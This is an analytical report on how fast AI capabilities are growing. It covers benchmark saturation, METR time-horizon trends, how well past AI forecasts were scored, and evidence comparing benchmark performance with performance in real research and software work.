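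People usually measure a year's progress by comparing scores on the same test, but a test often stops being useful before the year is over. Companies stopped reporting MMLU scores once their models had scored around 90%. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so Lee estimates that a model can legitimately score at most about 93%. Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder replacement, appeared in early 2025. The best score on it was 13.4% at first and had risen to 44.7% by April 2026.

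Someone who followed only the headline scores would have seen them drop from about 90% to 13% while the models were improving. The new test shows a large gain after its first year, but that gain can't be compared with the gains on MMLU. Ho and colleagues' method of joining benchmarks addresses this problem, but few readers of a launch announcement will do the calculation.

Benchmarks change quickly even for specialists. Epoch AI added nine benchmarks to its tracking in June 2026 and another 13 in early July, seven of which also count towards the ECI. METR changed its tasks in January 2026 and again in November, so its charts from the beginning and end of the year use different sets of tasks.

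People also change what they count as intelligence. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a blog post written soon after GPT-4 appeared, defends this habit on the grounds that researchers learn what a test measures only when a machine passes it. Early computer scientists assumed that a machine would have to master thinking to play chess, but programs came to play well by searching through possible moves, which had little to do with general intelligence. Similarly, most people would have said that an excellent result in an advanced school biology exam required substantial reasoning, until GPT-4 achieved one with what the post describes as shallow reasoning and a vast store of knowledge.

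Revising a definition of intelligence can be reasonable, but it doesn't justify counting the progress as zero. People do this when they measure only how far models are from meeting the newest definition. If the definition becomes more demanding as fast as the models improve, that distance never shrinks, however quickly they improve.

The post can be tested fairly because it named what AI lacked. It said the tasks AI had mastered needed no context and would take a person only a few minutes. It also expressed doubt that scaling up existing designs would be enough for long creative work or would give models long-term memory. AI has since far exceeded the limit of a few minutes, at least on software tasks, where METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The doubt about memory has held up better, judging by the results of EBR-bench.

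### The comparison with Covid-19

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on AlphaGo Zero at Google DeepMind, published a blog post called *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He later discussed it on a podcast episode, *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?* Schrittwieser compared the debate about AI with the first weeks of Covid-19, when politicians and journalists still treated a pandemic as a remote possibility although the trend in cases already showed that one was coming.

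Schrittwieser saw two similar mistakes in the debate about AI. Some people notice that models still make errors in programming or design and conclude that AI will never do such work well, although a few years earlier it could not do it at all. Others try two successive models, notice little difference in conversation and conclude that progress has stopped. Schrittwieser pointed instead to METR's time horizons and to GDPval, which compares AI work with that of human experts, and used the trends to make predictions for specific dates.

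His second point is sound. With a doubling time of 131 days, two successive models should often seem alike, so their similarity is no evidence of a plateau. The comparison with a pandemic is weaker in other ways. Epidemiologists know that cases multiply because each infected person infects others, while the growth in AI depends on companies spending much more every year, which they can stop doing. Cases are also easy to count, but AI capability has no obvious unit. Epidemics eventually level off, so early exponential growth is a poor guide to their final size.

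Covid-19 also spread much faster than AI has improved. In March 2020, recorded cases in the United States rose from a few dozen to 200,000, or about 12 doublings in a month. The time horizon of AI models takes 131 days to double, so 12 doublings take more than four years. People can therefore doubt AI progress for years without seeing evidence as decisive as what Covid-19 doubters saw within weeks.

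A common objection is that "you can't see it yet" can excuse any lack of evidence, and that people could say it even about a technology that isn't improving. If exponential progress produces little visible change early on and a lot later, then nothing anyone sees could count against the claim that progress is exponential.

The objection holds against anyone who says no more than that, but not against a claim with a quantity, a rate and a date. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, a model released a year from now should have a horizon 6.9 times as long as today's best. If its horizon is only twice as long, it will be 1.8 doublings short, about 2.4 times the standard error in the rough calculation above, and the claim will be in serious doubt. On these figures, noise could explain a lack of measured growth for about a year.

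Sceptics' claims can be tested in the same way. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that its inflection point, where growth is fastest in absolute terms, had already passed. They stressed that they were showing how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not offering a rigorous forecast of their own. Still, if their curve were right, each month after that point should have added fewer minutes to the horizon than the month before. Their paper came out in February 2026, the same month as Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about seven hours longer than that of Claude Opus 4.5. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was only 5.3 hours, so this one result couldn't settle the matter. The reports in November of tasks that take a person a week are harder to reconcile with the curve.

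*Exponentially counterintuitive* recommends writing down expectations and comparing them with what happens, because people who failed to imagine the growth are also reluctant to remember that they failed. To judge a year of AI progress, a user could save twenty tasks that today's best model fails and try them on the best model a year later. The user should also retry them on the old model, if it is still available, because it will solve a few by luck.

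## How have forecasts from these trends turned out?

Forecasters who relied on judgment in 2021 and 2022 mostly underestimated AI progress. Since 2025, extending the most recent trend has worked fairly well, while some people who expected it to steepen sharply were too early. Several forecasts for 2026 may never be clearly scored, because the tests have too few hard tasks left.

### Four years of progress in ten months

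In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prizes of $5,000 per question. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares their first predictions with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
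| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the program) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters gave full probability distributions, and both language results were far out in the tails. The record on MATH was 6.9% in 2021. The forecast of 12.7% meant the odds of a right answer would double in about ten months, but they grew nearly 14-fold. The forecasters had expected a score just above 50% in 2025, so almost four years of expected progress happened in the first ten months.

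Extending the trend on MATH would not have helped much, because the benchmark was new and barely had a trend. A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how fast scores on other benchmarks had risen after their launch. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

The size of the miss was also partly luck. Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts resolved. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if it had resolved a day earlier. But a separate group of forecasters, Samotsvety, had predicted the MATH score for 2026, and 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so by that standard Minerva was years early regardless of the exact date.

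Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and did much better. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. This miss is harder to excuse than the first, because Steinhardt had said beforehand that their median of 72.5% was too low, since combining two existing methods should give 74.2%.

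### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and some were "superforecasters", who have strong records of forecasting on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

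| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The two groups also overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected the cost of green hydrogen to fall to $3.50–4.50 per kilogram by 2024, but it was still $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

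The tournament also compared forecasters with a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Across the 38 questions that had resolved, individual forecasters failed to beat the algorithm. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but even the median showed no sign of beating it. This is weaker evidence about AI than it sounds, because most of the questions concerned other subjects, many of them slow-moving or about rare events that never happened. On those questions, an algorithm that predicted no change also beat the individuals, though the same prediction would have been far off on MATH.

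The misses of 2021 and 2022 are not independent either, because three groups of forecasters were wrong largely about one event, Minerva's result on MATH. It surprised Hypermind, Samotsvety and many of the tournament's superforecasters, whose first forecasts gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024.

### Forecasts for 2025

By 2025 forecasters had more data to extrapolate from, and they predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people surveyed by the website AI Digest.

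| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

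Respondents made their largest benchmark error on Cybench, partly because many of them reasoned that the test was hard, or that companies would avoid publishing alarming scores, instead of extending the trend in existing results.

People did extend a trend to forecast revenue, but the growth rate they used was too low. Many assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold, and it actually grew 4.8-fold. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was also out of date, as the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the true figure gives only $19 billion.

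These forecasters were not typical, since AI Digest recruited them mostly through its own newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They still underestimated the results on four of the five benchmarks, though only slightly on RE-Bench and FrontierMath.

### An upward bend that came late, or not at all

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had thought very fast progress was plausible in 2025. One sign of it would have been a model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. That would have required about three doublings in less than six months from the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, an increase of 1.3 doublings.

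In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt judged that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. The time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, and lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

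The second forecast has been too slow so far. If GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes on METR's newer tasks had doubled every 170 days, the frontier would have reached about 18 hours by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, available by then, can reportedly finish tasks about 40 hours long. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the new models around the end of 2025 had already exceeded Greenblatt's expectations, and that the next ones exceeded them again.

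*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, relied more heavily on an upward bend. It assumed that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. The doublings then take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, which add up to

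4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at the end of that period. Yet compared with a steady doubling time of four months, the horizon is only about 30% longer after one year and more than six times as long after two.

The AI 2027 scenario's time-horizon path comes in two versions because the graph published with it contained an error. The line on that graph put the 80% horizon at four hours at the end of 2025. In August 2025, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached only a little over an hour. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) finds that the 80% horizon had moved at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken line, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the same model.

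The second figure hardly tests the bend, though it sounds like a success, because a difference of 30% after a year is smaller than the error in METR's estimate for any single model. The real test comes at the end of 2026, when the central path reaches about three work weeks, or 120 hours, at 80% reliability. If the 80% horizon doubles every 3.6 months from Claude Opus 4.6 onward, it will be about nine hours by then. METR's alternative way of fitting the curve nearly doubles the February figure but would still leave the horizon under 20 hours, so on this measure the bend has not appeared when forecast.

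### One scenario, several grades

The AI Futures Project compared all its scenario's quantitative predictions with what happened and found that events had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, averaged over categories. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, mostly because nearly half of them concerned computing power, which grew at close to the forecast rate. OpenAI's revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year compared with a predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified for mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%.

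In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the grade to 70–90%. Some of the increase came from dropping the old benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench.

The verdict changed again three months later, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's tentative findings about Anthropic to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of that size by November.

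If METR is right, people known for expecting acceleration underestimated it over a three-month period. But METR's estimate has a wide range, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it, so outsiders can't yet treat the forecast as resolved.

Opinions about the future of AI have also changed more abruptly than the measurements. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes the pessimistic mood of October 2025, when the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later, Karpathy tried some new agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose at much the same pace throughout.

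AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, changed its forecasts in a similar way. During 2025, it moved its expected dates for advanced AI later. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them about a year and a half earlier, partly because of new models and partly because METR's revised set of tasks had shortened the measured doubling time for models that already existed.

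### Forecasts for 2026

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour working days by mid-2026. This was close to an extension of the long-run trend, since doubling every seven months from GPT-5's horizon would have given eight hours in late August 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, several months earlier than predicted, but its horizon at an 80% success rate was still far short of a working day.

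Schrittwieser also predicted that by the end of 2026 a model would match human experts across many industries. Whether one already does depends on the test. In GDPval's comparisons with human experts, the best model had reached 83% by March. But Hong reports that in November none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours, and she went a little higher in case growth had sped up. The table extends three trends from Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the time.

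| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 26 hours |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 45 hours |

Her median was therefore close to what the recent data then implied. Two weeks later, METR published results on its new tasks, which would have implied an estimate nearly twice as high. A forecaster told to "follow the trend" still has to choose which years and tasks to use, and here that choice mattered more than the adjustment she made by eye.

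By 5 March Cotra considered the forecast much too low. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and ten months remained in the year. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, but only four reliably. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. That requires a doubling every 107 days, almost exactly the 3.6 months that Faisal reports from November.

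Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific things AI might achieve, giving five an 80% chance and five a 20% chance. Her *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores them as of 13 August. Of the five likelier achievements, AI had clearly managed two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably managed a third, writing a simple visual novel. It was close to making a coherent four-minute film, and it was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Of the five less likely achievements, AI had arguably produced publishable mathematics but was nowhere near organising a wedding. Cotra estimates that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead of her forecasts and logistics roughly in line with them.

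Forecasts that extend a trend can also fail quickly. Researchers used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast time horizons for models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Their median forecast was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that the new model's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. This one model had already passed the forecast for 2028 and perhaps the one for 2030.

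### When the measure runs out

GPT-6 Astra also scored near the top of that test, so its horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Even the low end is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028, so that forecast was too low. A forecast of two hours would have been much harder to refute.

When a model solves nearly every task in a collection, the results can refute forecasts that were too low but provide little evidence against forecasts that were too high. Cautious forecasts will therefore be overrepresented among the refuted ones. Cotra's guess of 100 hours and the three work weeks in *AI 2027* are both far beyond METR's original tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes.

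Adding longer tasks helps, but it changes the measure partway through the forecast. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on the old tasks and 214 minutes on the new ones. A forecast of three and a half hours for August 2025 would have been wrong that summer but would have become right the following January because the tasks had changed.

Cotra raises a deeper difficulty, which is that few tasks are intrinsically a year long. A large software project may consist of jobs that take a few weeks each, which a team can do in parallel. If so, an AI that reliably handles two-week jobs might make progress on projects of almost any size, and its horizon in hours would jump or stop being meaningful. A forecast of 1,000 hours might then come true, but people would learn little from it about what the model can do.

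### The forecasts people remember

The forecasts in this section are a biased sample of predictions about AI. Most come from people who follow the field closely enough to write down a number, and some became well known because they were bold or turned out well. Steinhardt suspects a similar effect among experts, since those who register a forecast may be more likely to be right.

Many overly optimistic forecasts attract little attention when they fail. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of public predictions with verdicts, includes a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The best score by then was 37.2%. Another forecast was for a small model, as capable as GPT-4 and able to learn continuously, within six months. Judging whether AI forecasts tend to be too high or too low requires counting failures like these as well as the surprises of 2022, when forecasts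 were too low.

Many forecasters also grade themselves, choosing how to average their results and which predictions still count. The 2022 tournament avoids most of these problems because its organisers fixed 172 questions in advance and report on them as they resolve. Only 38 had resolved by mid-2025, and the next large group is due in 2030.

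## Do the trends hold in real work?

AI models do much worse on real work than on benchmark tasks that would take a person equally long. It is less clear whether they are also improving more slowly at real work, because most of the evidence covers only one point in time and the few comparisons over time have conflicting results.

The time horizon can be lower in real work than on METR's tasks and still grow as fast, just as a constant error in METR's human times would not change the doubling time. If the horizon in some job is always 1/32 of the horizon on METR's tasks, and both double every 131 days, the job stays five doublings, or about 22 months, behind. But if the horizon in that job doubled every 262 days, the ratio between the two would also double every 262 days, and the benchmark would become a steadily worse guide to the job.

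### Why benchmark tasks differ from jobs

A benchmark task usually comes with complete instructions and everything needed to solve it, and a program checks the result. An employee often has to work out what the problem is, who has the relevant information and when the work is good enough. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but he points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

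Training widens this difference because reinforcement learning works best where software can check answers. Newsroom America explains that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The tasks easiest to train on are therefore also the easiest to benchmark, so rising scores can overstate progress on other tasks.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmark designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from older ones, not to compare models with people. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark has become a leading indicator of AI progress, although its design isn't good enough for that.

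The tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench are repairs to real open-source software. In March 2026, METR compared its results with real work by asking project maintainers, who decide which changes go into the software, whether they would accept AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. They would have rejected about half. Tests can show that a program now behaves correctly, but not that another programmer can read and maintain the new code.

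A reduction of that size can greatly shorten a time horizon. If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes at every task length, a model that passed every test would get only half of its changes accepted. A model that sometimes failed the tests would have no 50% horizon.

### Work without an answer key

In November 2026, METR added tasks that need judgment and that no program can score. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

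Models have improved at designing evaluations, though. According to Faisal, METR rates Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". We can't calculate a growth rate from these ratings because nobody knows how large the step between them is. METR also has few tasks of this kind.

Epoch AI tests models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Its staff grade the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% means that AI could take over the task. In October 2026, the two best of the six models tested, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

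Hong and colleagues still count 65% as a failure, because they would have rejected or revised all of those results if a person had submitted them. Models did better at programming and data analysis than at open-ended work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 drew a chart too cluttered to use, even with many examples of Epoch's style.

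A model can meet most requirements and still finish almost no tasks. In a simplified example, if a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time. At 95%, it meets all ten 60% of the time. Steady improvement can therefore seem sudden to someone who counts only finished tasks, as on FrontierMath.

No model met Epoch's employee standard in the November round either. Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were nearly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If Epoch graded both rounds the same way, the best score rose from 65% to 82% within a month, but only for Anthropic's models.

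Epoch's test tends to hide progress because of how its tasks are chosen. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, no model will ever seem close to automating the rest.

A reader commenting on the October results cited the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. GPT-5 had a time horizon of more than three hours on METR's tasks, which suggests a large gap at the time between performance on those tasks and on real freelance work. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about the best current models.

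### Do developers finish faster with AI?

The time horizon measures what an agent can do alone. METR has also studied what happens when people use AI in their normal work. AI Engineer's account of a talk by METR's Joel Becker contrasts the two kinds of results.

In METR's first randomised trial, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released at the start of the trial, already had a time horizon of about an hour. An agent can finish many hour-long tasks alone and still slow down an expert, for example if explaining the problem and repairing the result takes the expert longer than the work would have taken.

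One trial is weak evidence about developers in general. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeated trials might find if their results varied as much as those of trials in medicine and economics. The 95% range ran from tasks taking 55% less time to 193% more, and the probability of a slowdown was between 66% and 79%. By this estimate, repeated trials could find large gains or large losses even without further progress in AI.

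METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made this trial less reliable. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed withheld some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people decline. Some participants ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. The tasks on which AI saved the most time were the most likely to be missing, so METR thinks the true speed-up was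 probably larger than the measured one.

The returning developers took 1.19 times as long to do a task with the earlier AI tools as without AI, and 0.82 times as long with the later ones. They were therefore about 1.45 times as productive with the later tools as with the earlier ones, but the uncertainty is so wide that METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a slightly stronger claim, that the newer models "cause material acceleration".

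In November 2026, METR reported a pilot that compared a newer model with an older one and found a 1.8-fold speed-up. Such a comparison measures improvement directly and doesn't require anyone to work without AI. A single pilot can't establish a trend, but the result is in the same direction as the change between the two trials.

In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median answers were that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is so large, and its first trial had shown that developers' estimates of their own speed can be unreliable.

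Even accurate answers can differ because people change what they work on. METR distinguishes AI's effect on the tasks people did before, on the tasks they do now, and on the value of their work. Suppose a tool would have taken a developer 20 hours to build but was worth only 5 hours of effort, so nobody built it. With AI, it takes 2 hours. The developer is ten times as fast at this task but gets 5 hours' worth of value from 2 hours of work, a 2.5-fold gain, and may be hardly any faster at older tasks. The developer could therefore accurately report a tenfold gain while an employer accurately reports a much smaller one.

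### Success rates inside OpenAI

The best evidence on growth in real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which tracks how often agents complete the tasks OpenAI's researchers give them. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

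A sequel in November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, used an updated method. The table shows the shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows are a rough calculation that applies METR's curve to the two success rates for each month. It treats every task in a group as if its length were the midpoint of the group's range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

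| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon in OpenAI's real work grew 2.6-fold in seven months. It doubled about every five months, which is within the range of estimates for METR's own tasks since 2023. But if GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, the horizon in OpenAI's real work is 18 times shorter. That gap is 4.2 doublings, or a delay of about 18 months at 131 days per doubling.

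The data are better evidence of growth in the 50% horizon than in the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon seems to have hardly grown, but that estimate extends the curve to tasks of about a quarter of an hour, using only data on tasks of two hours or more. If agents had done worse in October, succeeding on 32% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would have been longer, at 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would barely have changed.

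OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in capability. As researchers come to trust agents more, they may assign harder problems, which would lower the success rate. They may also learn which tasks agents do well and assign more of those, which would raise it. Success rates varied widely by task between August and mid-October, when agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models for users.

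### Naam's comparison

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses company data to argue that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do. Its figures for real work come from OpenAI's November post and Google's published description of its Gemini 4 Argon model. For each company, Naam takes the 80% horizon, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He then converts the ECI score of a matching model into the horizon it would imply on METR's tasks, and takes the ratio of the two horizons.

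Faisal puts the real horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and an "adjusted" 16 minutes at OpenAI, the same as in the rough calculation above. The extrapolated horizon is 41 times as long at Google, or about six hours, and 33 times as long at OpenAI, or about nine hours. The horizon in the *AI 2027* scenario is more than 110 times as long as either company's real one.

Naam also makes a second, much starker comparison. He estimates that the best model on 1 September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. (The first of these ratios implies 12 minutes at OpenAI, not 16, so he seems to have used an unadjusted figure here.)

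The first of the three objections he lists from critics is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. This is a serious problem for the larger ratios. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at a little over one hour. The best model on 1 September scored 7.5 points higher on the ECI, a gain that has corresponded to one and a half to two doublings of the horizon. That implies a horizon of three to four hours, or up to about eight with METR's alternative way of fitting its curve. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is more than three times the eight-hour estimate. METR's newer tasks may support a longer horizon, but much of the 133-fold gap could still come from converting ECI scores into horizons. The ratios of 33 and 41 depend less on that conversion.

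The second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The ECI gives little support for this, since OpenAI's best model roughly tied Anthropic's in November, but the 17-point lead on Epoch's own work suggests that the index could miss such an advantage. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. He calls on Anthropic to publish them, since outsiders cannot check whether it is far ahead until it does.

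Impossible tasks, the subject of the third objection, can greatly distort an 80% horizon. Suppose that nobody could complete 15% of the requests researchers make, perhaps because a file they mention doesn't exist. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With a slope of 1 on METR's curve, its 80% horizon would be a quarter as long as if every request were possible. With the shallower slope implied by OpenAI's October figures, it would be an eighth as long. If 20% or more of the requests were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. METR removes tasks with confusing instructions from its collection, but real work contains plenty of them.

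These objections cast more doubt on the exact ratios than on the general point that horizons are shorter in real work. Even if impossible tasks and the conversion each inflated a 33-fold gap by a factor of three, real horizons would still be almost four times shorter. OpenAI found that its agents do worse on work assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks.

Naam also claims that real horizons are growing much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. His evidence is OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October, and Faisal reports that the gap between forecast and real horizons has roughly tripled since June. METR's trend only about doubles in four months, so if the gap to that trend had tripled, OpenAI's horizon would have shrunk by a third. Most of the widening probably comes from the forecast curve. The *AI 2027* curve, for example, grows faster than exponentially. Four months is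 also a short period for estimating a growth rate, especially at a success rate that is hard to estimate, and the 50% figures from March to October show no such slowdown.

Agents with a short horizon can still be useful. If an agent has a 35% chance of completing a six-hour task and checking its work takes half an hour, trying it saves a researcher 1.6 hours on average. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. That answer was hypothetical, but researchers' use of agents also rose quickly. The median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September.

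### From capability to economic effect

Even rapid progress on real tasks may change the economy slowly. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Someone can accept every growth rate measured by METR and still expect hospitals or law firms to take decades to reorganise their work.

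They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This gap can widen even if both grow at the same rate. If the time horizon on open-ended tasks rises from 1 hour to 10 while the horizon on verifiable tasks rises from 10 hours to 100, the difference grows from 9 hours to 90, but the ratio stays the same. A widening gap in hours is therefore not evidence that performance on open-ended tasks is improving at a slower rate.

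Simple arithmetic explains part of the delay. If AI speeds up a share s of a job by a factor of k and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI can help with half of a job and makes that half ten times as fast, the whole job becomes 1.8 times as fast. Making that half a hundred times as fast makes the whole job only 2.0 times as fast, because the other half, which may consist of meetings, approvals or physical work, still takes as long as before. OpenAI expects the same in its own research, where it expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of people's effort and become the main bottlenecks. A large gain then requires AI to take on more kinds of work, and the growth of the horizon on software tasks doesn't measure whether it does.

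Many people also hardly use AI. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). Better models make no difference to the work of people who don't use them. Much of the effect on the economy will also depend on what people do with AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than in its previous survey.
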